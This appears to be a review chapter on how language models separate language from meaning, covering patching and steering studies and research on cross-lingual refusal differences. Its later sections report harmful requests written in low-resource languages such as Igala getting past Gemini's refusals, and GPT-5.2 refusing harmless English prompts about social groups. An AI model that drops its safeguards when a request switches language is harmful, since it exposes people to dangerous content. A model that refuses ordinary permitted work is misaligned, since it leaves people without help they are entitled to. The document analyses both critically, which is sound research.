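In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a sentence asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese. The answer depends on an operation (finding the opposite), an operand ("small") and a language.

The researchers first trained an auxiliary network to imitate parts of the model using 30 million more interpretable features. They used it to trace which features contributed to the answer, then tested the resulting explanation by changing those features in Claude itself. There were three kinds of replacement:

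- **Operation.** In the middle layers, at the last token, they suppressed the features for opposites and inserted features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt. Claude answered with a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
- **Operand.** In early layers, at the word for "small", they replaced features for size with features for temperature from the English word "hot". Claude gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language.
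- **Language.** In the first few layers, at the last token, they replaced the features that detect the language of the text. Claude answered the same question in the new language.

The first two replacements are more informative about shared meaning, because features from an English prompt worked in French and Chinese. Of the 27 features the researchers had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three simplified diagrams of what influenced the answer. A feature can therefore be active in every language and matter much more in some than in others.

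The shared features for "large" had stronger direct effects on English words, while answers in French or Chinese relied more on features for saying a word in that language. Lindsey and colleagues describe English as the default output. The concept features are not entirely language-neutral, even though the experimenters could change the concept and the output language separately.

To change the operation, the researchers inserted the synonym features at six times their normal strength, though the answer switched at about four times. That threshold was similar in all three languages, which supports the idea of a shared operation. But because the interventions had to be so strong, the selected features probably make up only part of how Claude represents the operation. The auxiliary network also leaves out how attention heads weight different tokens, and the features for opposites seem to turn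 "small" into "large" through that process. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they present are the successes.

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* reports that altering a few frequently active language features in the final layers also changes the output language. The term "language features" covers both early features that detect the language of a prompt and late features that select words in a language.

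### How independent are the two parts?

A successful patch shows that a model can combine a concept from one prompt with a language from another. For the two to be fully independent, changing the language must also have the same effect for every concept. Suppose that after a change to Italian, "libro" leads its nearest rival by 10 points in the logits (the model's scores before conversion to probabilities), and "limone" leads by 5. If there are no other serious rivals, their probabilities are 0.99995 and 0.993. Judged by these probabilities, both patches look completely successful, even though the lead for "libro" is twice as large.

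The choice of test material also makes the concept and the output language more likely to appear separate. Dumas and colleagues used words for easily pictured things, such as books and lemons, and note that they did not test words like the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, which has no ready equivalent in many languages. Körner and colleagues tested only nouns. Fierro and colleagues used only facts that the models recalled correctly, which left too few examples to analyse either XGLM or EuroLLM in Japanese, Hebrew or Persian. Patching experiments need a model that can do the task, so they provide less evidence about languages that the model understands poorly.

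Even if a model represented language and meaning completely independently, a later decision could still depend on language, as in the earlier example of a refusal rule with a language penalty. Patching could help distinguish such a penalty from a weaker representation of meaning. Copying the language coordinate from a harmful English request into its Swahili translation would restore refusal only if the model had the penalty, while copying the harm coordinate would restore it only if the representation of meaning was weaker in Swahili.

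### Input language and intended output language

Such an experiment would have to specify which language it changes. The *input language* is the language of the text the model reads, and the *intended output language* is the language it is about to answer in. Both are Swahili when someone asks in Swahili how to boil an egg and gets a Swahili reply, but the intended output language becomes English if the person adds "answer in English".

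Translation prompts separate the input language from the output language. When Dumas and colleagues replaced the middle-layer states at the final quotation mark of a French-to-Chinese prompt with those from a German-to-Italian prompt, the answer changed from Chinese to Italian, although the word to be translated was still French. When they instead replaced the state at that word with one from German text, the answer stayed in Chinese.

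The antonym and fact-recall prompts cannot separate the language of the text from the language of the output, because each prompt is in the language of its expected answer. The experiment in which Chang and colleagues shifted XLM-R's states using the mean state for each language has the same limitation, since a missing word is normally in the language of the text around it. A direction computed from ordinary French and English text may therefore combine the information that the text is French with the information that the next word should be French.

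Translating a harmful request from English into Swahili usually changes the language of the reply as well as the request. If the model then answers instead of refusing, the cause could be the Swahili input or preparing to reply in Swahili. Testing the request in both languages, each with an instruction to answer in English or in Swahili, would help to separate these explanations. Fewer refusals for Swahili input, whatever the answer language, would suggest that the cause is how the model processes the request, while fewer refusals whenever the answer must be in Swahili would suggest that it is how the model prepares the reply.

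## Steering the language of the answer

A model can understand the Swahili egg question but answer it in English, or begin in Swahili and drift into English after a few sentences. Researchers call both faults *language confusion*. Possible remedies include further training, as in *TLPO* (2026), and steering, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Steering's successes and side effects also give evidence about how far language can be separated from content.

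### Measuring language confusion

Marchisio and colleagues published the Language Confusion Benchmark in 2024. In its monolingual part, the model should answer in the language of the prompt. In its cross-lingual part, the prompts are in English and request an answer in another language. A program then identifies the language of each line of the answer.

The main score is the line-level pass rate, which papers define in different ways. Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, define it as the share of lines in the expected language. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) defines it as the share of answers in which every line is in the expected language. If ten answers each have nine lines in the expected language and one in English, the first definition gives 90 percent and the second gives 0.

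A separate word-level score detects words in the wrong script, so it can find English words in a Hindi answer but not in a French one. An English word is not always a mistake, since English terms often keep the meaning precise. *TLPO* therefore reports results both with English counted as confusion and with it counted as neutral. For models that write out their reasoning, *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) scores the reasoning and the final answer separately, since a model may reason in one language and answer in another.

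How often models fail to answer in the requested language depends heavily on the prompt. Sterz and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B wrote 91 percent of its lines in the requested language when the prompt was in English. The figure was 33 percent on MultiQ, a set of questions they asked in seven other languages, because the model tended to reply in the language of the question. It did worst when asked to switch to English, writing only 12 percent of lines in it.

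Unrelated text in the prompt can also change the language of the answer. In *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (2026), a Hindi distractor made Llama-3.1-8B answer 58 percent of trivia questions in Devanagari, while four other models did so at most 1.2 percent of the time. Llama's accuracy fell by 29 points, but the test required an exact match with the expected answer, so some answers marked wrong may have been correct answers in Hindi.

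### ReCoVeR

ReCoVeR, the method of Sterz and colleagues, starts from FLORES-200, a collection of the same sentences in 200 languages. At each layer, the researchers compute the language mean v_l for every language l. They then average these means over all languages to get a vector c, which represents the content that the translations share. What remains is the representation of the language:

r_l = v_l − c

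If the model should answer in the language of the prompt, ReCoVeR scales this vector to length 1 and adds it to the hidden state with strength α:

h → h + α r_l / ‖r_l‖

If the answer should be in a different language, ReCoVeR also steers away from the language of the prompt:

h → h + α (r_target − r_source) / ‖r_target − r_source‖

In the earlier example with two questions, the English mean was (0.5, 0) and the Chinese mean was (0.5, 3). Their average is c = (0.5, 1.5), so r is (0, −1.5) for English and (0, 1.5) for Chinese. Subtracting the English r from the Chinese r gives (0, 3), or (0, 1) after scaling. With α = 1, the English egg question moves from (0, 0) to (0, 1), a third of the way to its Chinese translation.

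The vector c cancels out of the second formula, leaving the same difference between two language means that Chang and colleagues used on XLM-R. ReCoVeR fixes the length of the step and applies it in every layer to every token except the first. The residual stream carries each change forward, so small steps can add up.

#### Effect on the language of the answer

The method works best when the question and the answer should be in different languages. The table gives the share of lines in the requested language and the share of MultiQ questions that the model answered correctly in that language.

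| Model | Benchmark lines, English prompts | MultiQ lines, other prompts | MultiQ correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.0 → 97.9% | 33.1 → 93.7% | 16.6 → 25.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.3 → 95.2% | 58.0 → 88.1% | 27.8 → 32.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 81.8 → 94.5% | 35.7 → 76.1% | 17.9 → 27.4% |

These prompts also told the model which language to use. When Sterz and colleagues deleted that instruction, steering alone still worked better than the instruction alone for Llama and Gemma.

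In the monolingual setting, most models had little room to improve, and the fixed vectors brought almost no improvement. Gemma, the only model with much room, fell from 88.4 to 87.8 percent. A second version, ReCoVeR+, learns an additional correction from 4,400 translated prompts and answers, and raised Gemma to 98.1 percent.

#### Effect on the content

Sterz and colleagues conclude that ReCoVeR largely preserves task performance. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Llama's accuracy stayed within 0.4 points in five languages. But the model had to output only the letter of its choice, so this result does not measure the quality of longer answers.

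The MultiQ results are less reassuring. Accuracy rose for all three models, but some of the rise follows automatically from the change of language, because a correct answer in the wrong language counts as wrong. Before steering, Llama wrote 33.1 percent of its lines in the requested language and answered 16.6 percent of questions correctly, so the ratio of the second figure to the first was about one half. After steering, the ratio was about a quarter. The comparison is rough because one figure counts lines and the other counts answers. The questions on which Llama originally used the right language may also have been easier.

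The Swahili results are firmer evidence that steering does damage. Steering raised the share of lines in Swahili from 38.6 to 72.4 percent, but the share of questions that Llama answered correctly in Swahili fell from 22.2 to 13.1 percent. Llama must therefore have stopped giving some of the correct Swahili answers that it gave without steering.

Steering can also improve the content of an answer. When Llama was asked a question in German about the star closest to Earth and told to answer in French, it replied in German that the star was Proxima Centauri. With ReCoVeR, it correctly named the Sun, in ungrammatical French.

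### Neurons, dimensions and SAE features

ReCoVeR shifts the whole hidden state, but other methods try to change only the parts that carry language.

#### Language-specific neurons

Tang and colleagues, who introduced the LAPE score, also changed the output language by switching on or off the neurons they had selected with it. Also in 2024, Kojima and colleagues selected neurons whose activity predicts the language and replaced that activity.

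Later results with such neurons are mixed. Sterz and colleagues found that, on the cross-lingual benchmark, the neurons raised Llama 3.1's pass rate from 91.0 to 93.6 percent but lowered Gemma 2's from 81.8 to 75.3 percent.

#### Four hundred dimensions

Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions*, built a steering method on the few dimensions that Zhong and colleagues had seen change between the internal and the output language. They ran 50 sentences in the target language through the model and compared the average state in a middle layer, usually layer 20, with the average in the last. They picked the 400 coordinates that differed most, about a tenth of the total in most of their models. During generation, they overwrote those coordinates at one layer:

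h[i] → α μ[i]

Here μ is the average state in the last layer for the target language. The other coordinates stay as they are.

The test prompt asked the model to "Translate an English sentence into a target language" without naming the language, so steering had to specify it. The researchers measured how often the output was in the right language, then scored only the outputs that were, using BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The averages cover translation into French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese.

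| Model | Method | Right language | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Neurons (Kojima) | 60.8% | 12.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | Neurons (Tang) | 72.3% | 20.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 400 dimensions | 91.1% | 18.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | Neurons (Kojima) | 47.4% | 9.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | Neurons (Tang) | 53.9% | 21.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 400 dimensions | 96.9% | 16.7 |

Overwriting dimensions changed the language more often than using Tang's neurons, but the neurons gave higher BLEU scores. Those scores may overstate how well the neuron method works, because they exclude every sentence on which it failed. The dimension method's success rate also varied between models. It was 93.9 percent in Llama 3.1 8B but only 55.6 percent in Aya 23 8B, even though Zhong and colleagues searched for the best layer and strength for each model.

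Steering strength (α) also affected the content of the answer. In one example with Llama 2 7B, the Chinese translation left out the clause "even if the prices are higher" at α = 0.5 and was good at 0.7. At 0.9, it translated "chain" in "chain store" with a literal word for something linked together. Across the experiments, higher strengths generally lowered BLEU. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a strong intervention leaves the model less freedom to plan its sentence.

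Each language's 400 coordinates overlap with those of other languages. In Llama 2 7B, Chinese and Japanese shared 193, and French and Chinese shared 105, while two random sets of 400 would share about 39. Some of the coordinates may have little to do with language, because comparing a middle layer with the last one also picks up other changes just before the model chooses a word. When the researchers instead compared English with the target language in the last layer, on average only 45 percent of the selected coordinates were the same.

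#### SAE features

Because most published SAEs were trained on English text, *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) trained new ones for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on Wikipedia in 21 languages, and others on the same amount of English. To steer towards Arabic, it took the average feature activity on Arabic text, subtracted the average for the other languages, and added the difference to the model's features at one layer. The translation instruction was in a third language, such as German, so the steering had to override the prompt.

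The paper also proposes a way to choose the layer in advance. It computes a difference vector for each language and correlates every pair of them. If λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix, then

alignment = λ₁ / (sum of all eigenvalues)

separability = 1 − alignment

and the best layer should be one where both are about 0.5. Low alignment would mean too little shared structure for fluent output, and low separability would mean too little information about the particular language. The rule selects a region around layers 13 to 15 in Llama, and layers 14 and 23 in Gemma.

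This explanation has a weakness, because alignment measures how closely the differences between languages follow a single axis, not how much the languages share. Each vector is one language's mean minus the mean of the others, so the vectors cannot all point the same way. If half the languages lie at one end of an axis and half at the other, the largest eigenvalue is the only nonzero one and alignment is 1, its maximum, even though the two groups are as far apart as possible.

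The rule did pick some of the better layers, but none of them gave reliable control. These are the results for Llama with the multilingual SAEs, where spBLEU is a version of BLEU suited to many scripts:

| Layer | Right language | spBLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 54.2% | 4.4 |
| 13 | 58.2% | 16.1 |
| 15 | 57.0% | 22.5 |
| 19 | 24.1% | 23.4 |
| 25 | 0.1% | 3.8 |

At the recommended layers, the output was in the right language little more than half the time. Gemma reached 54.4 percent at layer 14 but only 24.3 percent at layer 23. The paper emphasises improvements over published SAEs, which never exceeded 2.4 percent for Llama. Training on many languages brought a smaller benefit. At layer 15 of Llama, the English-only SAEs produced the right language slightly more often than the multilingual ones, at 60.9 percent, but with a slightly lower spBLEU of 21.0.

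#### A direct comparison

*CLaS-Bench* compares several methods on 70 open-ended questions in 32 languages. If F is the share of answers in the right language and R is their relevance, as rated by another model, the score is

2FR / (F + R)

A method that always produces the right language but has a relevance of 0.5 scores 0.67. On a scale of 100, the averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were:

| Method | Score |
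|---|---|
| Difference between language means | 84.5 |
| Language-specific neurons | 80.1 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 67.7 |
| Direction from a linear probe | 48.6 |
| SAE features | 42.3 |

The researchers chose the best layer and strength for each steering method, which gives steering some advantage over a plain instruction. Probes still scored low, even though they identify languages in this model almost perfectly. A probe needs only a direction that separates the languages. Moving a state along that direction does not necessarily take it to where the target language's states lie, whereas the difference between means points directly there.

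Steering was much weaker in languages with less training data. The difference between means scored 15.6 for Maltese, 32.9 for Georgian and 49.8 for Swahili, while a simple English instruction scored 68.7, 80.3 and 83.8. The model can evidently write relevant answers in these languages, so the low scores are due to the steering.

Steering for purposes other than changing the language can also make a model's output worse. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), difference vectors that steered Gemma-2-2B towards a concept harmed fluency and instruction-following far more than naming the concept in the prompt did.

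### Late steering against code-switching

Sometimes the goal is to stop a model from mixing languages, which linguists call code-switching. Goncharov, Kondusov and Zaytsev (2025), in *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching*, worked with two small models and changed only their last two layers. They pooled the states of translated sentences in both languages and used principal component analysis to find the axis v along which the states varied most. Since the content was the same in both languages, they expected this axis to separate them. If p is a state's position on the axis, measured from the average, steering changes it to

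p → (1 + s) p

A coefficient of s = −1 would delete the language component. The best values for steering towards English mostly lay between −2.2 and −5, which reverse and enlarge the component. For example, if English is negative, s = −3.5 moves a state from 2 to −5, well onto the English side. But it also moves an English state from −2 to 5, which may be one reason why small changes in s could turn fluent text into endless repetition.

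The researchers tested passages from TED talks that began in English and switched language midway. Steering lowered the code-switching index of Llama-3.2-1B's output from 0.64 to 0.03 for Chinese, compared with 0.02 for English-only input. For Spanish, the index fell from 0.62 to either 0.23 or 0.11, depending on how they chose s.

A model that repeats one English phrase never switches language, so a low index does not rule out poor text. Steering also fell well short of restoring the predictions Llama made for the fully English passage. With Spanish, the overlap in the 50 most likely next tokens rose only from 11 to 31 percent. Goncharov and colleagues did not test whether the continuations preserved meaning. For Hindi in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the best coefficient was +5, and they infer that the main axis there represented something other than language.

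A different method using principal components scored only 15.1 in *CLaS-Bench*. It subtracted the target language's mean, then computed the components from the variation within that language. Subtracting the mean removes the difference between languages that steering relies on, and Chang and colleagues had found that the remaining variation was much the same across languages.

### Generating text in low-resource languages

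In *Want Better Synthetic Data?*, Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) used steering to produce training examples in 11 languages, including Amharic, Maltese and Javanese. Four models wrote short texts with a given topic or sentiment. The researchers trained a small classifier on these texts and tested it on human data.

The experiments used two kinds of vector. A language vector was the mean for one language minus the mean for the others. A quality vector was the mean for human-written text minus the mean for the same text after machine translation into another language and back. Each vector was added at about 21, 48 or 74 percent of the model's depth.

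When the prompt contained no example texts, language vectors raised the classifier's F1 score by an average of 1.7 to 3.2 points, depending on the model and layer. Quality vectors raised it by 2.0 to 4.6 points and worked most consistently in the early layers. These gains depend on choosing the best strength for each language and task. With a single strength per layer, language vectors in the early layers helped in 73 percent of cases, down from 86 percent.

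Better training data did not always produce better text. At higher steering strengths, the Llama models often repeated themselves or returned nothing. Early steering with language vectors lowered the ratings that another model gave Llama 3.1 70B's output for fluency, correct labels and use of the right language, each by about 10 percent.

The results for the two kinds of vector also make it unclear why the method works. In the early layers of the Llama models, the quality vector for most languages pointed almost exactly opposite to the language vector, yet both helped. At layer 7 of Llama 3.1 8B, the language vector raised the Slovak score by 4.0 points and the quality vector by 4.3. Moving towards the Slovak mean and moving away from it can hardly both make the text more Slovak. Cegin and colleagues found that steering often made the texts more varied, which is a more plausible explanation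 for the gains. Adding random vectors of the same length would show how much the direction matters.

### Why studies recommend different layers

The studies recommend almost every part of the network, but they also set the model different tasks:

| Method | Layers | What the prompt indicates | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCoVeR | All | The target language | Correct answers in the right language |
| 400 dimensions | One, between 19 and 29 | No particular language | Translation |
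| SAE features | One, around 13 to 15 in Llama | A different language | Translation and summaries |
| Principal component | Last two | A mixture of languages | No code-switching |
| Low-resource generation | One, preferably early | The target language | Useful training data |

Changing only the prompt can change which layer is best for steering. In *Multilingual Steering by Design*, steering Llama towards the prompt's language worked better the later the layer, while steering it towards a different language worked best in the middle layers. In Gemma, steering towards the prompt's language worked best in the early layers.

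A given strength also has less effect at later layers, because hidden states usually grow longer from layer to layer. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 5 turns a state of length 10 by 27 degrees, but a state of length 40 by only 7 degrees. Zhong and colleagues and *CLaS-Bench* both found that later layers need stronger steering. *Multilingual Steering by Design* used the same strength at every layer, 5 for Llama and 100 for Gemma, so its failure at layer 25 of Llama could mean that the steering was too weak. The scores there were close to zero for language and poor for translation, as they would be if the output had stayed in the prompt's language.

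An early change leaves the model more layers in which to adapt its answer. Zhong and colleagues obtained higher BLEU scores by intervening at earlier layers, and suggest that the later layers could then adjust the wording. A late change has to override an output language that is already set, since in the patching experiments the last token's state determined that language by the middle layers. But a late change also leaves most of the processing undisturbed.

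ReCoVeR gives a different kind of evidence, because it steers every layer at once. When Sterz and colleagues left out one layer at a time in Qwen, performance fell most without layer 1 or 2, and noticeably without any one of layers 22 to 27. Steering the other layers did not fully make up for leaving out layer 1, but this does not show that steering layer 1 alone would work.

### Does the model normally use these directions?

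Steering along a direction can work even if that direction is only part of the model's usual mechanism. Suppose a model answers in French when x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1. A French prompt sets both numbers to 0.6, and an English prompt sets both to 0. Raising x₁ to 1.2 makes the model answer an English prompt in French, although in normal use x₁ never gets that high and the model needs x₂ as well. This would also explain why changing a few neurons in the same Llama model could work nearly as well as shifting the entire residual stream.

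Removing a direction is a better test of whether the model normally uses it. In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) looked for SAE features that were active on every sample sentence in a language, then discarded those also active on every sequence of random tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, this left fewer than five features per language. Deleting the top two at a layer made the model substantially worse at predicting text in that language and had little effect on other languages. The effect was generally larger in later layers. The model therefore relies on these features when it processes ordinary text, although worse predictions do not show that it would answer in the wrong language.

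English was an exception, because deleting its features changed almost nothing. Wong and colleagues suggest that information about English is spread over many features and mixed with general concepts. In the example above, if the threshold were 0.5 instead of 1, deleting x₁ would leave x₂ at 0.6 and the model would still answer in French, even though it normally uses both features. A test for English would therefore have to remove many features together, which would also damage meaning if those features represent general concepts.

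## Observed refusals when the same question is asked in different languages

Outside researchers usually cannot read a commercial model's hidden states, but they can send it the same request in several languages and compare the answers. This tests the model as people actually use it, but a difference in refusals between languages can have causes unrelated to how the model represents language.

### Harmless prompts in English and Swahili

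In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) asked two commercial models to complete sentences about social groups. They combined 50 templates, such as "A [group] tends to...", with groups defined by race, religion, age, disability and five other characteristics. This gave 4,900 English prompts, which they translated into Swahili with Google Translate. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts (3.4 percent) and none of the Swahili ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused none in either language.

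Race and ethnicity accounted for 104 of the 169 refusals. The paper gives refusal rates of 17.8 percent for "Black person", 11.8 percent for "Asian person" and 8.9 percent for "Jewish person". These figures match 30, 20 and 15 of the 169 refusals, so they may be each group's share of the total. They are probably not refusal rates, which would be multiples of 2 percent if each group appeared once in each of the 50 templates. If they are shares, GPT-5.2 refused 30 of its 50 English prompts about a Black person, or 60 percent.

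The English behaviour is the faulty one here. Some of the templates encourage a stereotype, but none requires dangerous content, and GPT-5.2 completed thousands of similar sentences about other groups. Counting refusals as a sign of safety would wrongly rate the English behaviour as safer.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 reacts to English keywords rather than meaning. Either fault from the earlier refusal example would also produce their result. Suppose a prompt about race scores 0.6 in English, just above the refusal threshold of 0.5. A language penalty of 0.6 lowers the Swahili score to 0, while weakening the meaning to 45 percent of full strength lowers it to 0.27. The model answers in both cases. The study included no harmful prompts for comparison, so its results cannot distinguish the two faults.

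They also applied the logit lens to Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open model. Its predictions for 27 pairs of prompts diverged as the layers got deeper, which they take as preliminary evidence of separate pathways for English and Swahili. But the predictions should diverge anyway, because the next word is English in one case and Swahili in the other. They report no refusals from Qwen, so this test does not explain GPT-5.2's refusals.

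### Harmful requests in four West African languages

Gemini's record on harmless prompts says little about how it treats harmful ones. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, tested the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 14 harmful requests in English, Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers. If R_EN is the refusal rate in English and R_L the rate in another language, the share of refusals lost is

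1 − R_L / R_EN

The paper's results do not follow this formula:

| Language | Refusal rate (approximate) | Published value | Value from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Yoruba | 55% | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Igbo | 50% | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Hausa | 40% | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Igala | 35% | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The published values are the English refusal rate minus the rate in the other language. The refusal rate in Igala was 55 percentage points lower than in English, a relative reduction of about 61 percent.

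Faruna notes that the loss is smallest in Yoruba, which has the most text online, and largest in Igala, which has the least. But with only 14 requests per language, one answer moves the rate by 7 points. Yoruba and Igala differ by about three answers, which is too few to establish a ranking.

The gap between English and the other languages is much larger, but the study's design probably exaggerates it. The English requests were short and blunt, while Faruna wrote the others separately in each language and set them in situations familiar to its speakers, so wording changed along with language. Faruna states that language matters more than wording, but gives no separate refusal rate for English requests set in the same situations.

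The program detected refusals partly by searching for English phrases such as "I cannot", so it could have missed refusals in other languages. If Gemini had refused 90 percent of the Igala requests but the program had recognised only 39 percent of those refusals, the measured refusal rate would still have been 35 percent. A second rule counted any answer under 20 words as a refusal, which could have raised the measured rate. However, Faruna describes one harmful answer in each of the four languages, so some of the failures to refuse were real.

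Faruna calls the ratio "Refusal Centroid Drift", where a centroid is the average position of a cluster of hidden states. The name comes from a hypothesis that safety training ties refusal to English token sequences, and that requests in low-resource languages lie too far from those sequences to trigger it. The ratio measures lost refusals, whatever their cause. Faruna acknowledges that the study did not measure any hidden states, and describes the accompanying diagrams of drift as illustrative.

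### Political questions in Chinese and English

Current models are trained on a great deal of both Chinese and English text, so poor comprehension is a less likely explanation for a gap in refusals between the two languages. Most of the evidence concerns political questions, where a difference may be deliberate because Chinese regulations require companies to restrict political content.

In their peer-reviewed study *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, asking each question in up to 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The five models from outside China refused between 0 and 2.8 percent of the time.

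Pan and Xu report that models refused more often in Chinese than in English, although any difference must be negligible for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which refused almost nothing in Chinese. Within each model, refusal rates differed much less between the two languages than they did between Chinese and foreign models.

The Chinese models also refused far less often when asked 30 less sensitive questions, such as one about China's law against domestic violence, so a general failure to understand Chinese is an unlikely cause of the refusals.

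Refusal rates that count only explicit refusals can miss part of the difference between languages. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave four Chinese models requests for help with lawful political activity, such as writing a statement or organising a petition. When the models failed to help, they were less likely to refuse openly in Chinese than in English and more likely to deflect, avoiding the request without declining it. The finding comes from a preprint, and the coding of the Chinese-language answers is still preliminary.

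Models made outside China also refuse more often in some languages than in others. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) asked models about political figures and found that GPT and Claude refused more often in Chinese than in other languages. The Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek refused most often in Arabic. But the study sometimes counted an answer as a refusal when the model said it did not know the person, so gaps in the models' knowledge could explain part of the difference.

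Answers can also change with the language without any refusal. In its *Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that this Chinese model's answers agreed with about 26 percent of the Communist Party's talking points when questions were asked in Chinese and 7 percent when they were asked in English.

### Chinese in two scripts

Traditional and Simplified Chinese offer a closer comparison, because a question can keep the same words and grammar while many of its characters change. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, asked seven models to "tell me about" 1,147 subjects that are sensitive in China, including censored keywords and the names of political prisoners. They asked about each subject ten times in each script. They also asked in English for an answer in one script or the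 other. The table gives the number of refusals, with totals for both scripts together.

| Model | Chinese prompts, Simplified | Chinese prompts, Traditional | Chinese prompts, total | English prompts, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 726 | 524 | 1,250 | 1,386 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 220 | 282 | 502 | 459 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2,665 | 4,392 | 7,057 | 2,728 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 905 | 677 | 1,582 | 737 |
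| Llama 3.2 | 237 | 267 | 504 | 339 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1,078 | 1,511 | 2,589 | 1,270 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2,019 | 2,182 | 4,201 | 1,822 |

With Chinese prompts, the difference in refusal rates between Simplified and Traditional characters was statistically significant for every model except Llama. Four models refused more often in Traditional characters and two refused more often in Simplified. Ahmed and colleagues had expected censorship to affect Simplified Chinese more, because mainland China uses it and censors much of what people write in it. Their other measurements supported this, since answers in Traditional characters were more opinionated. The refusals mostly showed the opposite pattern, so exposure to censored text is not a simple explanation for them.

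The control questions asked about 491 neutral nouns. With Chinese prompts, refusals differed significantly between scripts only for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and with English prompts only for GPT-4o Mini and Llama 3.2. This control is weak because neutral nouns are so far below the threshold for refusal that even a large shift between scripts would leave the decision unchanged.

Six of the seven models refused less often when the question was in English, even though the answer had to be in Chinese either way. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refusals across both scripts fell from 4,201 to 1,822 with English prompts. Only GPT-4o refused slightly more. This suggests that the language of the question matters more than preparing to answer in Chinese. The comparison is less controlled than the one between scripts because it depends on translation, and a model may recognise a dissident's name in Chinese characters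 but not in Latin letters.

### Rival explanations and how to exclude them

#### Provider-side filters

A company can block a request before it reaches the model, or hide the answer afterwards. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) intercepted the traffic between a browser and five Chinese chat services. When they asked Qwen who leads China, the model wrote a full answer naming Xi Jinping, and the website replaced it with an error message. Someone who saw only the screen could easily have recorded this as a refusal by the model.

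These filters depend on language too. Ablove and colleagues asked 80 questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. The input filters of Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao blocked exactly the same questions in the two Chinese scripts, but a largely different set in English. Qwen blocked two questions about disputed sovereignty in English that it usually answered in Chinese.

Queries sent through a programming interface instead of a website can also return an error in place of an answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) shows DeepSeek's interface returning the error "Content Exists Risk". Ahmed and colleagues counted such errors from Gemini as refusals, which may account for some of Gemini 1.5 Flash's many refusals.

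Running an open model locally, without an external filter, rules out filtering as the explanation. Llama 3.2 was the only model that Ahmed and colleagues ran this way, and the only one that showed no significant difference between scripts for Chinese prompts. A single model is not enough evidence to conclude that filters caused the differences in the others.

#### Judge error

Researchers usually use a program to read thousands of answers, and it may work less well in some languages. Zhang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge stereotypes and sentiment. When they tested it on posts about stress, it was 90 percent accurate in English and 82 percent accurate in Swahili, although the translation may have caused some of the drop. They do not explain how they identified refusals, so they could have missed some in Swahili.

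Pan and Xu reduced this risk by translating the English answers into Chinese and searching all the answers for the same Chinese phrases. But one of the phrases was "I do not know", so the search again could not separate ignorance from refusal.

To rule out errors by the judging program, bilingual readers should label a random sample of answers in each language without seeing the program's labels. The sample has to include answers that the program counted as compliant, or the readers won't find the refusals it missed. Liu and colleagues had two people label 480 answers, and their labels closely matched those of the AI reviewers.

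#### Translation errors

Native speakers who checked the Swahili prompts found grammatical mistakes and wrong names for groups. Google Translate, for example, translated "Sikh" as "Msikh" instead of "Mkalasinga". Zhang and colleagues still say that the gap in refusals is entirely independent of translation quality. That claim is too strong, because a garbled name might not trigger a refusal that the correct name would. But such errors would have to affect all 169 prompts to explain the whole gap.

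To check the translations, another translator could put the Swahili prompts back into English, and these versions could be given to GPT-5.2. If the model still refuses them, the Swahili prompts preserved whatever causes the refusal. Several independent Swahili translations of each prompt would also show whether refusals vary as much between those translations as between Swahili and English.

#### Cultural readings and training text

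Even an accurate translation can change a question. In the supplement by Pan and Xu, one Chinese prompt is about "六四事件", literally the "June Fourth incident", and its English version is about "the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and massacre". Both refer to the same events, but only the English one mentions a massacre. The language of a question may also lead the model to assume the user lives in a particular country.

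Varying the place and the language independently would help test whether assumptions about the country explain why refusals differ between languages. Liu and colleagues set otherwise identical requests in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place, and the Chinese models refused more often when the place was China. If refusal rates still differ between languages when the place is invented and both versions state where the user lives, assumptions about the country are a less likely cause.

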